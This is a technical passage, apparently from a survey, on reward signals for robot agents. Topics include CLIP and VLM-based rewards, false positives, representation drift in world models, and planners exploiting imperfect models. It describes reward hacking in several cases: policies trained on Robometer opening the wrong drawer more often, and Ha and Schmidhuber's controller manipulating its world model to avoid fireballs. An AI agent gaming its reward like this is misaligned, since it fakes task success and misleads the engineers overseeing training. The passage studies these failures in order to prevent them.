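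In practice the cosine similarity barely changes as the robot works. Suppose it is 0.27 when the block is in the bin and 0.25 when the block is on the table. An agent that keeps the block in the bin for 100 steps collects a total reward of 27, and an agent that never moves collects 25. A shadow could change the reward as much as moving the block into the bin does. The absolute level of the similarity means little because CLIP's training loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding the same constant to every cosine would leave the loss unchanged.

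A second sentence, called a baseline prompt, gives the score something to be compared with. Suppose the frame of the finished task has a cosine of 0.27 with the goal sentence and 0.25 with "a red block on a table". Multiply both by 100, roughly the scale CLIP uses in its own training, and convert them to a probability:

p = e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²⁵) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

If the two cosines are swapped for a frame of the untouched block, p is 0.12. A change in lighting that raises both cosines equally doesn't change p. But the scaling also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.02 in one cosine can move p from 0.88 to 0.5.

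The result also depends on which sentences the engineer supplies. With five alternatives at 0.25 instead of a single alternative, the same frame gets e² / (e² + 5), or about 0.60. The probabilities add to 1 over the listed sentences, so a frame that fits none of them, such as a block hanging over the rim, can still get a high probability for the goal if the alternatives fit even worse.

### Early results with CLIP

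Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, instead projected the image vector onto the line between the baseline and goal vectors, which removes whatever doesn't distinguish the two sentences. Because the projection may also remove something relevant, they mixed the projected vector with the original. Most mixtures worked better than either vector alone.

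Rocamonde and colleagues' main experiment used the plain cosine to train a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each described by one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned to kneel, sit in a lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, succeeding in every episode. It managed hands on hips in 64% of episodes and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. Crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect that CLIP's scores didn't distinguish the two. One author judged success by watching videos of the best of four runs, counting an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

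The method worked reliably only with realistic rendering and a very large model. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic ones and 100% with a better camera angle as well. It succeeded in 0% of episodes with three smaller versions of CLIP and 100% with the largest public version. The agreement between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it did not predict the size at which the agent would start to succeed.

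In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) used the same kind of probability as above to compare the goal sentence with a fixed random sample of other goals. If this probability exceeded a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. Their agents learned to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated phone. The true reward, which the agents never saw during training, rose along with the CLIP reward, with a consistent gap between the two. Increasing the vision-language model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved both the reward's accuracy and the agents' performance.

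Wording mattered too. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" trained better agents than "Open [app]", probably because captions usually describe pictures and rarely give instructions.

### Scoring changes, videos, pairs and shuffled frames

Later designs mostly try to get a more useful signal out of the same kind of model. *Reward-Zero*, by Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), rewards change between frames. It scores each frame with

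Φ = 0.7 · sim(frame, sentence) − 0.3 · sim(frame, first frame)

and can pay the difference between successive scores, plus a bonus near completion. An agent that stands still gets nothing from the difference, however high the cosine is to begin with. On 18 pairs of successive frames from successful simulated recordings, Φ rose in 13. When a VLM captioned each frame and a text encoder compared the caption with the goal, the score rose in 12, so the clearer advantage is speed: 5 milliseconds per frame against 2 seconds. The penalty for resembling the first frame has an obvious weakness, which is that knocking the cabinet over also makes the scene look different. Zhang and colleagues trained robots with Φ added to a hand-designed reward, so their training results don't show how well it works alone.

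*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use foundation models to evaluate robots, including three influential early designs. RoboCLIP embeds the video of a whole episode, compares it with the embedding of a sentence or a demonstration video, and gives the agent one reward at the end. A video can show whether a drawer was opening or closing, which a single frame of a half-open drawer can't. LIV, by the team behind VIP, learns from videos of people in kitchens to place a sentence near images of the outcome it describes, so the distance to a sentence can serve as a reward.

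RL-VLM-F gives a VLM two images and a task description, and the VLM picks the image that shows the task closer to completion. A small network then learns a utility u for each image that explains these choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

so a utility gap of 2 corresponds to choosing A 88% of the time. Utilities learned this way only rank images like those in the comparisons. If neither image shows the task done, one of them still gets the higher utility. The reward confusion found in systems that learn from human preferences can arise here as well.

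Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames of a recording and prompts a VLM to estimate the percentage of the task completed at each frame. Without shuffling, the VLM could produce plausible estimates by giving each frame a higher number than the one before. Researchers often test such estimates by their correlation with the frames' true order in successful demonstrations. But a program that ignores the images and outputs the elapsed time at each frame gets a perfect score on this test.

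### General-purpose reward models for robots

Since 2025, several groups have trained VLMs specifically to judge robots. Most robot recordings show successes, so a model trained on them sees few examples of failure. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successful videos into failures by changing the instruction or by cutting the video off when the task was only partly done. With a new instruction, for example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They used another VLM to filter out bad labels. After adding human-scored attempts by robot policies, they had about 45,000 training videos, each scored from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect).

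On 2,831 test videos that people had checked, RoboReward's larger model was off by 0.665 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, GPT-5 by 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics, by 0.906. When Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller model without the artificial failures, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But on the test videos of real policy attempts, the error was 0.797 without the artificial failures and 0.806 with them. So the artificial failures mostly helped with test videos of the same type, and there is no evidence that they helped with failures a robot produces by itself.

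Lee and colleagues then used the models to improve a real robot arm's policy by reinforcement learning, with a single reward at the end of each episode. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

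Robometer, another general-purpose model, learned from more than a million robot recordings that include failed and clumsy attempts. It returns a progress estimate, a probability of success and a preference between two attempts. Robo-Dopamine compares the scene before and after a movement and returns a number, which can be negative if the robot undid some of its progress.

### Accuracy on failed attempts

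Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including these three, on 1,117 videos of robots running learned policies. The failures in the videos came from the policies themselves. People had marked when the robot completed each part of a task and when it undid that part.

The best evaluators gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of tasks, whereas random choice would pick that attempt in fewer than half. But some gave high scores to failures that resembled success, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper or placing an object at the wrong destination. At least half of these failures scored as high as a typical completed attempt under three evaluators (TOPReward, VLAC-8B and VLAC-Cut), while few did under Robometer and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

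Following progress within an attempt was much harder. The next table covers moments when the robot lost progress, for instance by dropping an object. Its second column gives the evaluator's correlation with elapsed time on successful attempts.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Share of setbacks detected | Share of reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
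| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| GVL, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 42% | 17% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |

RoboReward detected almost no setbacks, partly because its five-point scale is too coarse to capture small changes, but it was among the best at identifying completed attempts. An engineer could reasonably use it to select good recordings, or to give one reward at the end of an attempt as Lee and colleagues did, but not to reward each step.

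The general-purpose VLMs detected dropped objects far more often than misplaced ones. A drop looks like a setback in any task, but a misplaced object looks like progress unless the evaluator checks it against the instruction. None of the evaluators could report that the video showed too little to judge. When the video contained no evidence about the task, most evaluators that compare two frames still reported progress.

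### Negation, order and small objects

Similarity scores also miss differences in meaning that people would consider basic. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, fine-tuned CLIP and a video version of it on expert play from three games. They then took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and altered them so that the recording no longer satisfied the instruction. They put "do not" in front of the instruction, reversed the recording, swapped the order of two subtasks, or left one subtask out. The altered pairs still received high scores. Adding "do not" to an instruction may therefore have almost no effect on the reward, and an agent told to switch off a machine before repairing it may score much the same if it does the repair first.

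Some failures happen simply because the object is too small in the image. CLIP divides an image into patches before processing it. In one of Reward-Zero's tests, a robot had to insert a peg that was about 2 cm long and covered roughly 7 pixels of CLIP's input. The whole peg fitted inside one 32-pixel patch, so the insertion hardly affected the score.

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player's goal in the first room is to grab a key and leave. Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received rewards and found that the rewards were spread over large parts of the room. Agents also received rewards for falling off ledges.

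### Why false positives do more damage

A false positive rewards a failed attempt, and a false negative withholds the reward from a successful one. When successes are rare, false positives matter far more. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the evaluator misses 30% of successes and accepts 5% of failures. It then rewards 14 successes and 49 failures, so only 22% of the rewarded attempts are successes. Eliminating the misses raises this to 29%. Cutting the false positives to 1% of failures instead raises it to 59%.

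Training makes the difference larger, because an agent repeats whatever earned a reward. A missed success slows learning, but a false positive gives the agent something else to pursue. Huang and colleagues compared the two errors by corrupting an artificial reward. They either removed a set percentage of the genuine rewards, or kept them all and added a one-time reward of 0.1 at a set percentage of places on the map. The agents did worse with the false positives. The comparison isn't quite even, since 10% of a map contains many more places than 10% of a short list of subgoals, but a map also has many more places where a real evaluator could go wrong.

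They also give a theoretical argument that treats the reward as an estimate of how much more reward the agent can collect from a state. Underestimates leave a standard bound on the policy's shortfall intact, but a single overestimate can violate the condition the bound depends on.

On Minigrid, a maze game where the agent follows a sequence of instructions, an agent with no VLM reward scored 24.9, and one with a CLIP-based reward scored 12.4. An agent with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar places, and no VLM reward, scored 55.5. Huang and colleagues then made the VLM reward more conservative:

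r = max(b − f, 0)

Here b is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and f is how often the previous version of the policy passed that threshold. The agent can collect the reward only once per instruction, and an instruction that seems to be satisfied all the time gives little reward. With this change, the score on Minigrid rose from 12.4 to 37.5. Adding the exploration bonus raised it to 57.7, about the same as the bonus alone. The combination scored higher than the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge (0.267 against 0.174) but lower in Crafter (11.0 against 19.7).

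The threshold is part of the problem because Huang and colleagues set it so that most successes in a calibration set pass, which limits false negatives but not false positives. If failures score as high as successes, no threshold can separate them.

### When success and failure rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that training with a reward model can increase wrong behaviour while also improving the success rate. They asked a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and fine-tuned its policy using Robometer's success probability as the reward. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of task completion. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes and the upper drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points after training.

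| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward (8B) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

An engineer who watched only the success rate would conclude that Robometer was working. The usual accuracy check would agree. Before training, a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But this figure is an average over two kinds of failure. When the comparison was only with wrong-drawer episodes, a success scored higher 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer episodes made up about 17% of the failures, so

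0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × A

and A, the figure for all other failures, works out at about 0.91. Most other failures are episodes in which the robot achieved very little, and they are easy to recognise.

This kind of training keeps the new policy close to the old one. In the idealised case, it multiplies the probability of each episode by an exponential of its reward. Suppose that right-drawer episodes score 0.8 on average, wrong-drawer episodes 0.75 and other failures 0.2, and that training multiplies each probability by e^(2 × score). Starting from 17%, 14% and 69%, the shares become about 34%, 25% and 41%. Wrong-drawer episodes become more common even though they score lower than successes, because they replace other failures that score much lower.

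Luo and colleagues also tested this explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. From that policy's scores, they predicted which of three arrangements Robometer training would make worse. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

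Luo and colleagues also ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per condition. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's measure. Training with a modified score lowered the rate to 10.8%. To compute this score, they re-rendered each simulated episode with every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original position, so moving the wrong drawer could no longer look like progress. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator or another way to re-render the scene.

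### The objective in a second model's concepts

With this kind of reward, the engineer doesn't have to find which of the world model's unlabelled numbers represent "red block" or "bin", because the VLM has already learned from human-written captions to connect those words with pictures. The engineer can also replace the VLM without retraining the world model. In Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling task, switching to a larger version of CLIP was enough to turn complete failure into complete success.

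But the VLM's concepts are learned too, and they are no easier for the engineer to inspect than the world model's. Robometer accepted "open the middle drawer" as a description of episodes in which the upper drawer opened. Rewording the instruction helps only if the VLM can make the distinction. Rocamonde and colleagues tried other prompts for the poses the humanoid had failed to learn, with little improvement.

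A VLM can't score a planner's imagined latents directly, which creates a second translation problem. One solution is to decode the latents into video. World-Env, covered in Liang and colleagues' survey, scores imagined video and uses the scores as rewards. The VLM then judges generated images, though it was trained mostly on real ones. The humanoid's success rate depended heavily on realistic colours, so small flaws in the generated video could matter, and a policy could learn to exploit them. Another solution is to train a reward head that reads latents, using the VLM's scores as labels. The head would also learn the VLM's false positives, and it could still be inaccurate on imagined latents.

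*Grounded World Model* needs neither step because its latents are already aligned with language, but its planner can't distinguish outcomes that have the same embedding. If the upper and middle drawers look alike in the embedding space, more accurate predictions won't help the planner open the right one.

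## Keeping the objective valid while the learned features change

A pretrained vision-language model scores a given camera frame the same way throughout a robot's training because its weights don't change. But a world model's encoder often keeps training while the agent gathers experience, so the same frame can get a different latent later. Researchers call this representation drift. A goal latent or reward head saved earlier isn't updated to match the new encoder, so it can end up favouring a different outcome.

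### A rotated latent space

Suppose each latent is a pair of numbers on a circle of radius 1, so an angle identifies it. An engineer encodes a photograph of the goal, gets the point at angle 0, and saves it. The planner minimises the squared distance to this point, which is 2 − 2 cos θ for a latent at angle θ. Further training then rotates every latent by 30 degrees.

| Situation | Angle before | Cost before | Angle after | Cost after |
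|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | 0° | 0 | 30° | 0.27 |
| A situation on one side of it | −30° | 0.27 | 0° | 0 |
| A situation on the other side | 30° | 0.27 | 60° | 1.00 |

The planner now steers towards the situation that used to be at −30 degrees, where the cost is zero. A saved reward head fails in the same way. If it outputs the first number of the latent, the reward at the goal drops from 1 to 0.87, while the reward at the situation formerly at −30 degrees is now 1.

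A rotation of the latent space can make the objective invalid without changing the training loss. Rotation preserves the distance between any two latents, so the prediction error stays the same if the predictor rotates with the encoder. A penalty that pushes the latents toward an isotropic Gaussian also stays the same, because rotating that distribution doesn't change it.

Encoding the photograph again fixes this example. The new goal latent is at 30 degrees, and every situation has its original cost again. But this works only because rotation preserves distances. Suppose the latent also had a number for the block's colour, and further training dropped it because colour never helped with prediction. The re-encoded photograph of a red block in the bin would then match a blue block in the bin just as well.

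Gaining a feature can also change the goal. Suppose training adds a number that tracks the angle of the robot's wrist. A state with the block in place and the wrist turned might differ from the goal photograph by 0.6 in that number, giving it a cost of 0.36. A state with the wrist right and the block 30 degrees off has a cost of 0.27, so the planner chooses that state. The photograph always showed a wrist angle, but the angle didn't affect the cost until the encoder began to represent it. In the extreme case, nothing in the new features corresponds to the old goal, which alignment researchers call an ontological crisis.

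Changes in the scale of the latents cause problems for agents that earn a reward of 1 whenever the latent distance to the goal falls below a fixed threshold. If training doubles the length of every latent, the same threshold corresponds to half the distance on the old scale, and re-encoding the goal doesn't correct this.

### How far the latents of an exploring agent move

*Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) measured drift in RIG, the method with imagined goals, and in two variants that choose the autoencoder's training frames differently. RIG samples visited frames evenly. Skew-Fit gives more weight to frames to which the autoencoder assigns low probability, calculating each weight separately. DRAG, the paper's own method, trains a second network to put more weight on frames that the autoencoder models badly. This network gives similar frames similar weights, so the weights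 change less abruptly than Skew-Fit's.

Their measure is the average distance that the latents of a fixed set of frames move between two checkpoints:

dₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖μₜ(xᵢ) − μₜ₋₁(xᵢ)‖

where μₜ(xᵢ) is the average latent that the encoder at checkpoint t gives to frame xᵢ. In the rotation example, d would be 0.52. They drew the frames evenly from the whole maze, including places the agent hadn't reached, and compared checkpoints 40,000 training steps apart.

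Over 4 million steps in four mazes, DRAG's latents moved the most, and by similar amounts in every run. Skew-Fit's movement varied a lot between runs. RIG's latents almost stopped moving after a while, but this stability was a symptom of failure. In the maze that Castanet and colleagues plotted, the RIG agent never got past the first U-turn, so its encoder never learned to represent the rest. Better rules for choosing practice goals didn't solve this. With the best of them, RIG reached less than 60% of test goals on average, while DRAG reached 80% without one.

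Castanet and colleagues distinguish changes in what the agent's latent inputs mean, which destabilise the policy, from changes in which frames the encoder sees, which exploration requires. An engineer therefore can't treat all drift as a fault.

The measure d also can't distinguish a harmless rotation of the latent space from a scrambling that moves each point equally far. Comparing the distances between pairs of latents before and after the features change would separate the two, since a rotation preserves those distances. The success rates don't show how drift affects a stored goal, because the test re-encodes each goal image with the agent's current encoder.

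### Drift in language models under reinforcement learning

Two studies examined the internals of language models before and after reinforcement learning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned features. They trained a single autoencoder, with 12,288 features, on pooled activations from the original model and its later checkpoints, because autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would number their features differently.

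The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on mathematics for 600 steps. For each checkpoint, Du and colleagues divided the number of features active in both that checkpoint and the original model by the number active in either. This overlap fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. The autoencoder always activates 32 features at a time, so two sets with that overlap would share about 27. Most of the features that grew stronger concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas.

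Du and colleagues describe the drift as small and gradual. But their autoencoder leaves a little over half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the overlap doesn't measure any change in that part.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found larger changes in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Nabi fed it 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, calculated the direction in activation space that best separates the two groups at each layer, and then did the same for a public version of the model that had undergone reinforcement learning. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees, which is twice the rotation in the worked example. Directions taken from trained linear probes gave 0.445.

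The information survived, however. Probes fitted afresh to the later model separated the two groups perfectly, as they had in the original.

The figure of 0.45 probably overstates how far the model moved. Even within the original model, directions calculated in two ways had an average cosine of only 0.85 with each other, because many directions separate such different questions equally well. A classifier that used only the words in each question was also nearly perfect. The perfect scores come from directions tested on the same model they were fitted to, so they don't show how well an old direction would work after training, which is what matters for a saved objective.

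### What carries over to world models

Nabi's result implies that a probe refitted after each round of training can keep finding the block's position perfectly while a saved reward head, which reads the old direction, fails. Engineers who monitor a world model with probes should therefore also save the first probe and run it unchanged on later checkpoints.

Both studies found the most change in late layers. In Nabi's comparison, the two models' activations for the same question had a cosine similarity of 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last. Reward heads usually read late layers, so an engineer should measure drift at the layer the objective reads rather than average it over the network.

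The amount of drift measured in language models doesn't carry over to world models. The language models had learned most of their features before reinforcement learning began, whereas an exploring world model may have to build features for rooms and objects it has never seen. A language model's reward usually comes from a grader that scores the finished text, so the model's hidden states can drift without changing the reward. A planner's goal cost is computed directly from the latents, so drift can change it. Squared distance sums over every dimension of the latent, so even drift in features unrelated to the goal changes the cost, whereas projection onto a separating direction is unaffected by drift perpendicular to it.

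### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Rotated features | Lost features | New, irrelevant features | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | The model can't learn to represent anything new |
| Use a slowly updated copy | Delays | Delays | Delays | The agent acts on out-of-date features |
| Re-encode goals and replay data | Repairs | Doesn't repair | Doesn't repair | Storing the images and encoding them again |
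| Keep training the reward head | Repairs | May prevent, if the head also trains the encoder | Repairs, if the labels show they are irrelevant | Labels for every round of refitting |
| Add an anchoring penalty | Discourages | Discourages | Discourages | Slower learning of useful features |
| Read a separate frozen encoder | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | A second encoder that can't read imagined latents |

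World models built on DINOv2 or V-JEPA 2 keep the encoder frozen from the start, and Dreamer 4 freezes its transformer before it trains the policy on imagined reward. Freezing works best when the training data already cover the situations relevant to the goal. An agent that freezes its encoder early and then explores could, like the RIG agent, lack useful latents for places it has not yet reached.

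**Slow copies.** Castanet and colleagues let the encoder train freely but feed the policy from a second encoder that follows it slowly. After each update, the copy's weights φ′ move a fraction τ of the way towards the encoder's weights φ:

φ′ ← (1 − τ) φ′ + τ φ

(The paper's printed formula swaps the two fractions, but its description of τ = 1 as no smoothing fits this version.) A τ of 0.05, at which the copy closes half of any gap in about 14 updates, worked best. With τ = 1 training was less stable, and with τ = 0.01 the copy lagged too far behind.

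A slowly updated copy of the encoder gives the policy time to adapt, but it doesn't keep a stored goal valid. If the encoder's features rotate by 30 degrees and stay there, the copy's features eventually do the same. The agent also has to encode the goal image and the current frame with the same copy. If one goes through the fast encoder and the other through the slow one, the mismatch creates the error that the copy was meant to reduce.

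An agent that learns from recorded experience may store the latents of past frames, the goal latent it was pursuing, and the reward calculated from the distance between them. All of these go out of date when the encoder changes. To update them, the engineer has to keep the images, encode them again and recalculate the reward. Castanet and colleagues retrain their encoder every 5,000 steps at first and every 10,000 later, or about 430 times in 4 million steps. Re-encoding a buffer of up to a million frames each time would take roughly 350 million encodings. Re-encoding only the frames in each training batch as the agent draws them takes less computation.

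RIG and DRAG sample practice goals as random latents, so these goals have no image to re-encode after an encoder update. To preserve one, the agent would have to decode it into an image before the update and encode that image afterwards, which adds the decoder's errors to the goal.

DreamerV3 trains its reward head jointly with the encoder on replayed frames and their true rewards, so the head adjusts as the latents change. A head trained only once can be retrained after the encoder changes if the engineer stored each label with its image. Labels stored only with the old latents are useless for this, because the new encoder needs the images.

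How well a head keeps up depends on the shape of the latent space. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, analysed a linear head whose best weights change over time. Let e be the gap between the head's weights and the best ones, Σ the covariance of the features, and b the average of each feature multiplied by the training target. Under continuous gradient descent,

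de/dt = −2Σe − Σ⁻¹ db/dt

The first term closes the gap and the second reopens it. Along a direction where the features have variance 0.1, the gap closes ten times more slowly than where the variance is 1, and the same change in b reopens it ten times faster. Under steady change, the gap therefore settles at 100 times the size. Spreading the variance evenly avoids such weak directions, and Saheb Pasand and colleagues do this with a Gaussian penalty. The penalty helped an image classifier recover after they shuffled its labels, and it improved agents that play Atari games.

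These experiments changed the training targets, whereas a changing encoder changes the features. The formula assumes that Σ stays constant, and drift will usually violate that assumption. A pure rotation of evenly spread features leaves Σ unchanged, and the head then follows the rotation with a lag that grows with the rotation's speed. Penalizing collapse may also make planning worse, since Destrade and colleagues found that such a penalty made a Euclidean planning cost work less well.

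**Anchoring.** Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, discourage drift directly. They trained large language models to judge answers, using preference labels from a smaller model, and added a penalty:

L = L_pref + λ · (average squared difference between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy)

L_pref is the usual preference loss. In one test with Llama models, the large model was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than its small teacher on a dataset it hadn't trained on. Adding the penalty increased that lead to 8.2 points. On held-out examples from its training dataset, the lead rose from 1.7 to 3.6 points. The extra pass through the frozen copy added about 14% to the training time.

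Anchoring didn't always help. A Qwen model trained on the same dataset was 2.6 points worse than its teacher on one of the new datasets, and Le and colleagues don't claim that drift is the only cause of such failures. The weakest of the three penalties they tried, with λ = 0.0001, worked best. A weak penalty is also enough in the rotation example, because the rotation doesn't improve prediction or lower any other term in the loss. But useful new features have to lower the prediction loss by more than they raise the penalty. If a world model is trained from scratch, its early latents also aren't worth anchoring to.

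The objective can also use a separate frozen encoder, whose features stay fixed while the agent's own encoder keeps training. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on a language model with 8 billion parameters. Chu first trained and then froze a small network that computes a bonus from embeddings of the prompt and response and adds it to the ordinary reward. In one version, the embeddings came from a frozen copy of the language model, and in the other, from the model being trained.

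| | Embeddings from a frozen copy | Embeddings from the model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the bonus over 1,000 training steps | 0.002 | 0.087 |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with another model as judge | 90.8% | 87.1% |

Without the bonus, the win rate was 84.3%, so drift appears to have erased more than half of the bonus's 6.5-point gain. The variances are harder to interpret. A frozen network reading frozen embeddings always gives the same response the same score, so the remaining 0.002 must have another source, such as changes in the responses. That source may also account for part of the 0.087. The comparison comes from a single-author preprint. Only the bonus depended on the moving embeddings, while the main reward came from a separate model.

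A planner can't apply the frozen encoder's objective directly to imagined latents, because those latents use the representation of the world model's own encoder. The engineer would have to decode the latents into images or train a translator between the two representations, and the translator would need refitting as the world model changes.

### Goals that one part of the agent sets for another

In some two-level agents, the upper level periodically picks a goal latent, and the lower level earns reward for getting close to it. If the encoder keeps training, the upper level's past experience goes out of date. Suppose its records show that issuing the goal at angle 0 led to a reward of 5. If further training rotates the latents by 30 degrees, the situation that earned this reward is now at 30 degrees, but the record still pairs the reward with angle 0. The upper level may then issue the wrong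 goal, and the lower level's reward won't reveal the error because it only measures closeness to that goal.

No photograph exists for most of these goals. One repair is to replace the recorded goal with the state the lower level reached, encoded by the current encoder. The new record is accurate about what happened, but it may not match the goal the upper level set. If the goal was a block in the bin and the lower level left it on the rim, the repaired record associates the reward with a block on the rim. The lower level also improves during training, so the same goal can lead to a different result even with a frozen encoder.

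Castanet and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. They drew 100 candidate goals, used a small network to predict the agent's chance of reaching each, and favoured goals with a chance near one half. The network learned only from the last 500 episodes, which in the mazes covered at most 25,000 steps. The encoder retrained every 10,000 steps for most of the run, so these records spanned only a few versions of it. With DRAG's encoder, the agent reached more test goals under this rule than when goals were chosen at random. A short memory may therefore be enough to cope with drift when the choice depends only on recent success, but an upper level that learns which goals lead to reward in the long run needs older records.

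### Testing a fixed objective under a moving encoder

Of these studies, only Chu's compares a changing encoder with a frozen one while keeping the objective's weights fixed, and it uses a language model. It is unclear how common such experiments are for world models. None of the studies above measures how quickly a stored goal latent stops working as its encoder trains.

An engineer could test this with little compute in TwoRoom by training a model such as LeWorldModel, saving a set of goal latents and a linear probe for the dot's position, and then continuing to train the encoder on new recordings. At each checkpoint, the planner would try to reach the same goals twice, once with the saved latents and once with the goal images encoded again. If re-encoding restores the success rate, the features have mostly rotated. If it doesn't, a newly fitted probe shows whether the latent still contains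 the dot's position. If that probe works, the distance formula has stopped giving the position enough weight, and a new cost function might fix that. If it fails, the encoder has lost the position and needs retraining.

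## Limiting how far a planner or policy can exploit the objective

An objective over latent states has some errors even when the encoder is frozen. A planner acts on the candidate with the highest score, which may be high because the candidate is good or because it is overestimated. The more candidates the planner tries, the more overestimates it can choose from, whether they come from the predictor, a reward head or a vision-language model's false positives.

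### Why more search finds larger errors

Suppose N candidate plans are equally good, and each plan's score has an error drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the planner keeps only the plan with the highest score. The third column of the table gives the average error in that plan's score. The last column assumes instead that one plan in 1,000 gets a huge false score, and gives the chance that the candidates include at least one such plan. The largest search in the table is the one that *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) allowed CEM for each decision.

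| Candidates | Example | Average error of the winner | Chance of a huge false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No search | 0 | 0.1% |
| 9 | A very small search | 1.49 | 0.9% |
| 300 | One CEM round in LeWorldModel | 2.88 | 26% |
| 3,000 | A full LeWorldModel plan | 3.54 | 95% |
| 9,000 | CEM in Sommer and Schilling's tests | 3.83 | 99.99% |

These figures assume independent errors. CEM samples later candidates around the highest-scoring earlier ones, so their errors are correlated, and one falsely high score can lead the rest of the search to sample near it.

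Gaussian errors are fairly harmless. If plan quality varies with the same spread as the errors, the top-scoring plan of 300 scores about 4.07 above average, and half of that advantage is real. The planner overestimates its plan, but searching more still finds better plans. When errors are rare but huge, the winning plan's score is almost unrelated to its quality, and searching more makes the outcome worse. Learned models are probably closer to this second case when the planner can leave the training data, because their predictions there can be wrong by any amount.

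### A controller that cheated its model

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments (2018) with a shooter game in which the agent dodges fireballs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters in the model from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. The objective, the number of steps survived, was correct, but the controller raised its score by steering the model into predictions that the real game would never produce. The controller could also read the model's whole hidden state, which made such exploits easier to find.

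Their predictor outputs a probability distribution and samples from it, so they could make its predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. The table gives average survival times. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
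| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with almost perfect scores in the model did no better in the real game than random actions, which scored 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, so any policy would have scored well in the model. A higher temperature adds randomness, which makes a trick that depends on one precise prediction less reliable, but too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the real game to find the best temperature, and a designer who trains in the model to avoid real trials may have few such scores.

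### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University give a formal definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π if the world follows the transition rules T. The real rules T and the model's rules T′ are exploitable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

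Of the two policies, the one that scores higher under the model scores lower in the real environment. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because the model's predictions differ from what actually happens.

Their main theorem shows that the model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. There are two exceptions. In one, all the policies have the same return under T or under T′. In the other, T and T′ rank every pair of policies identically. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions and that every state is reachable.

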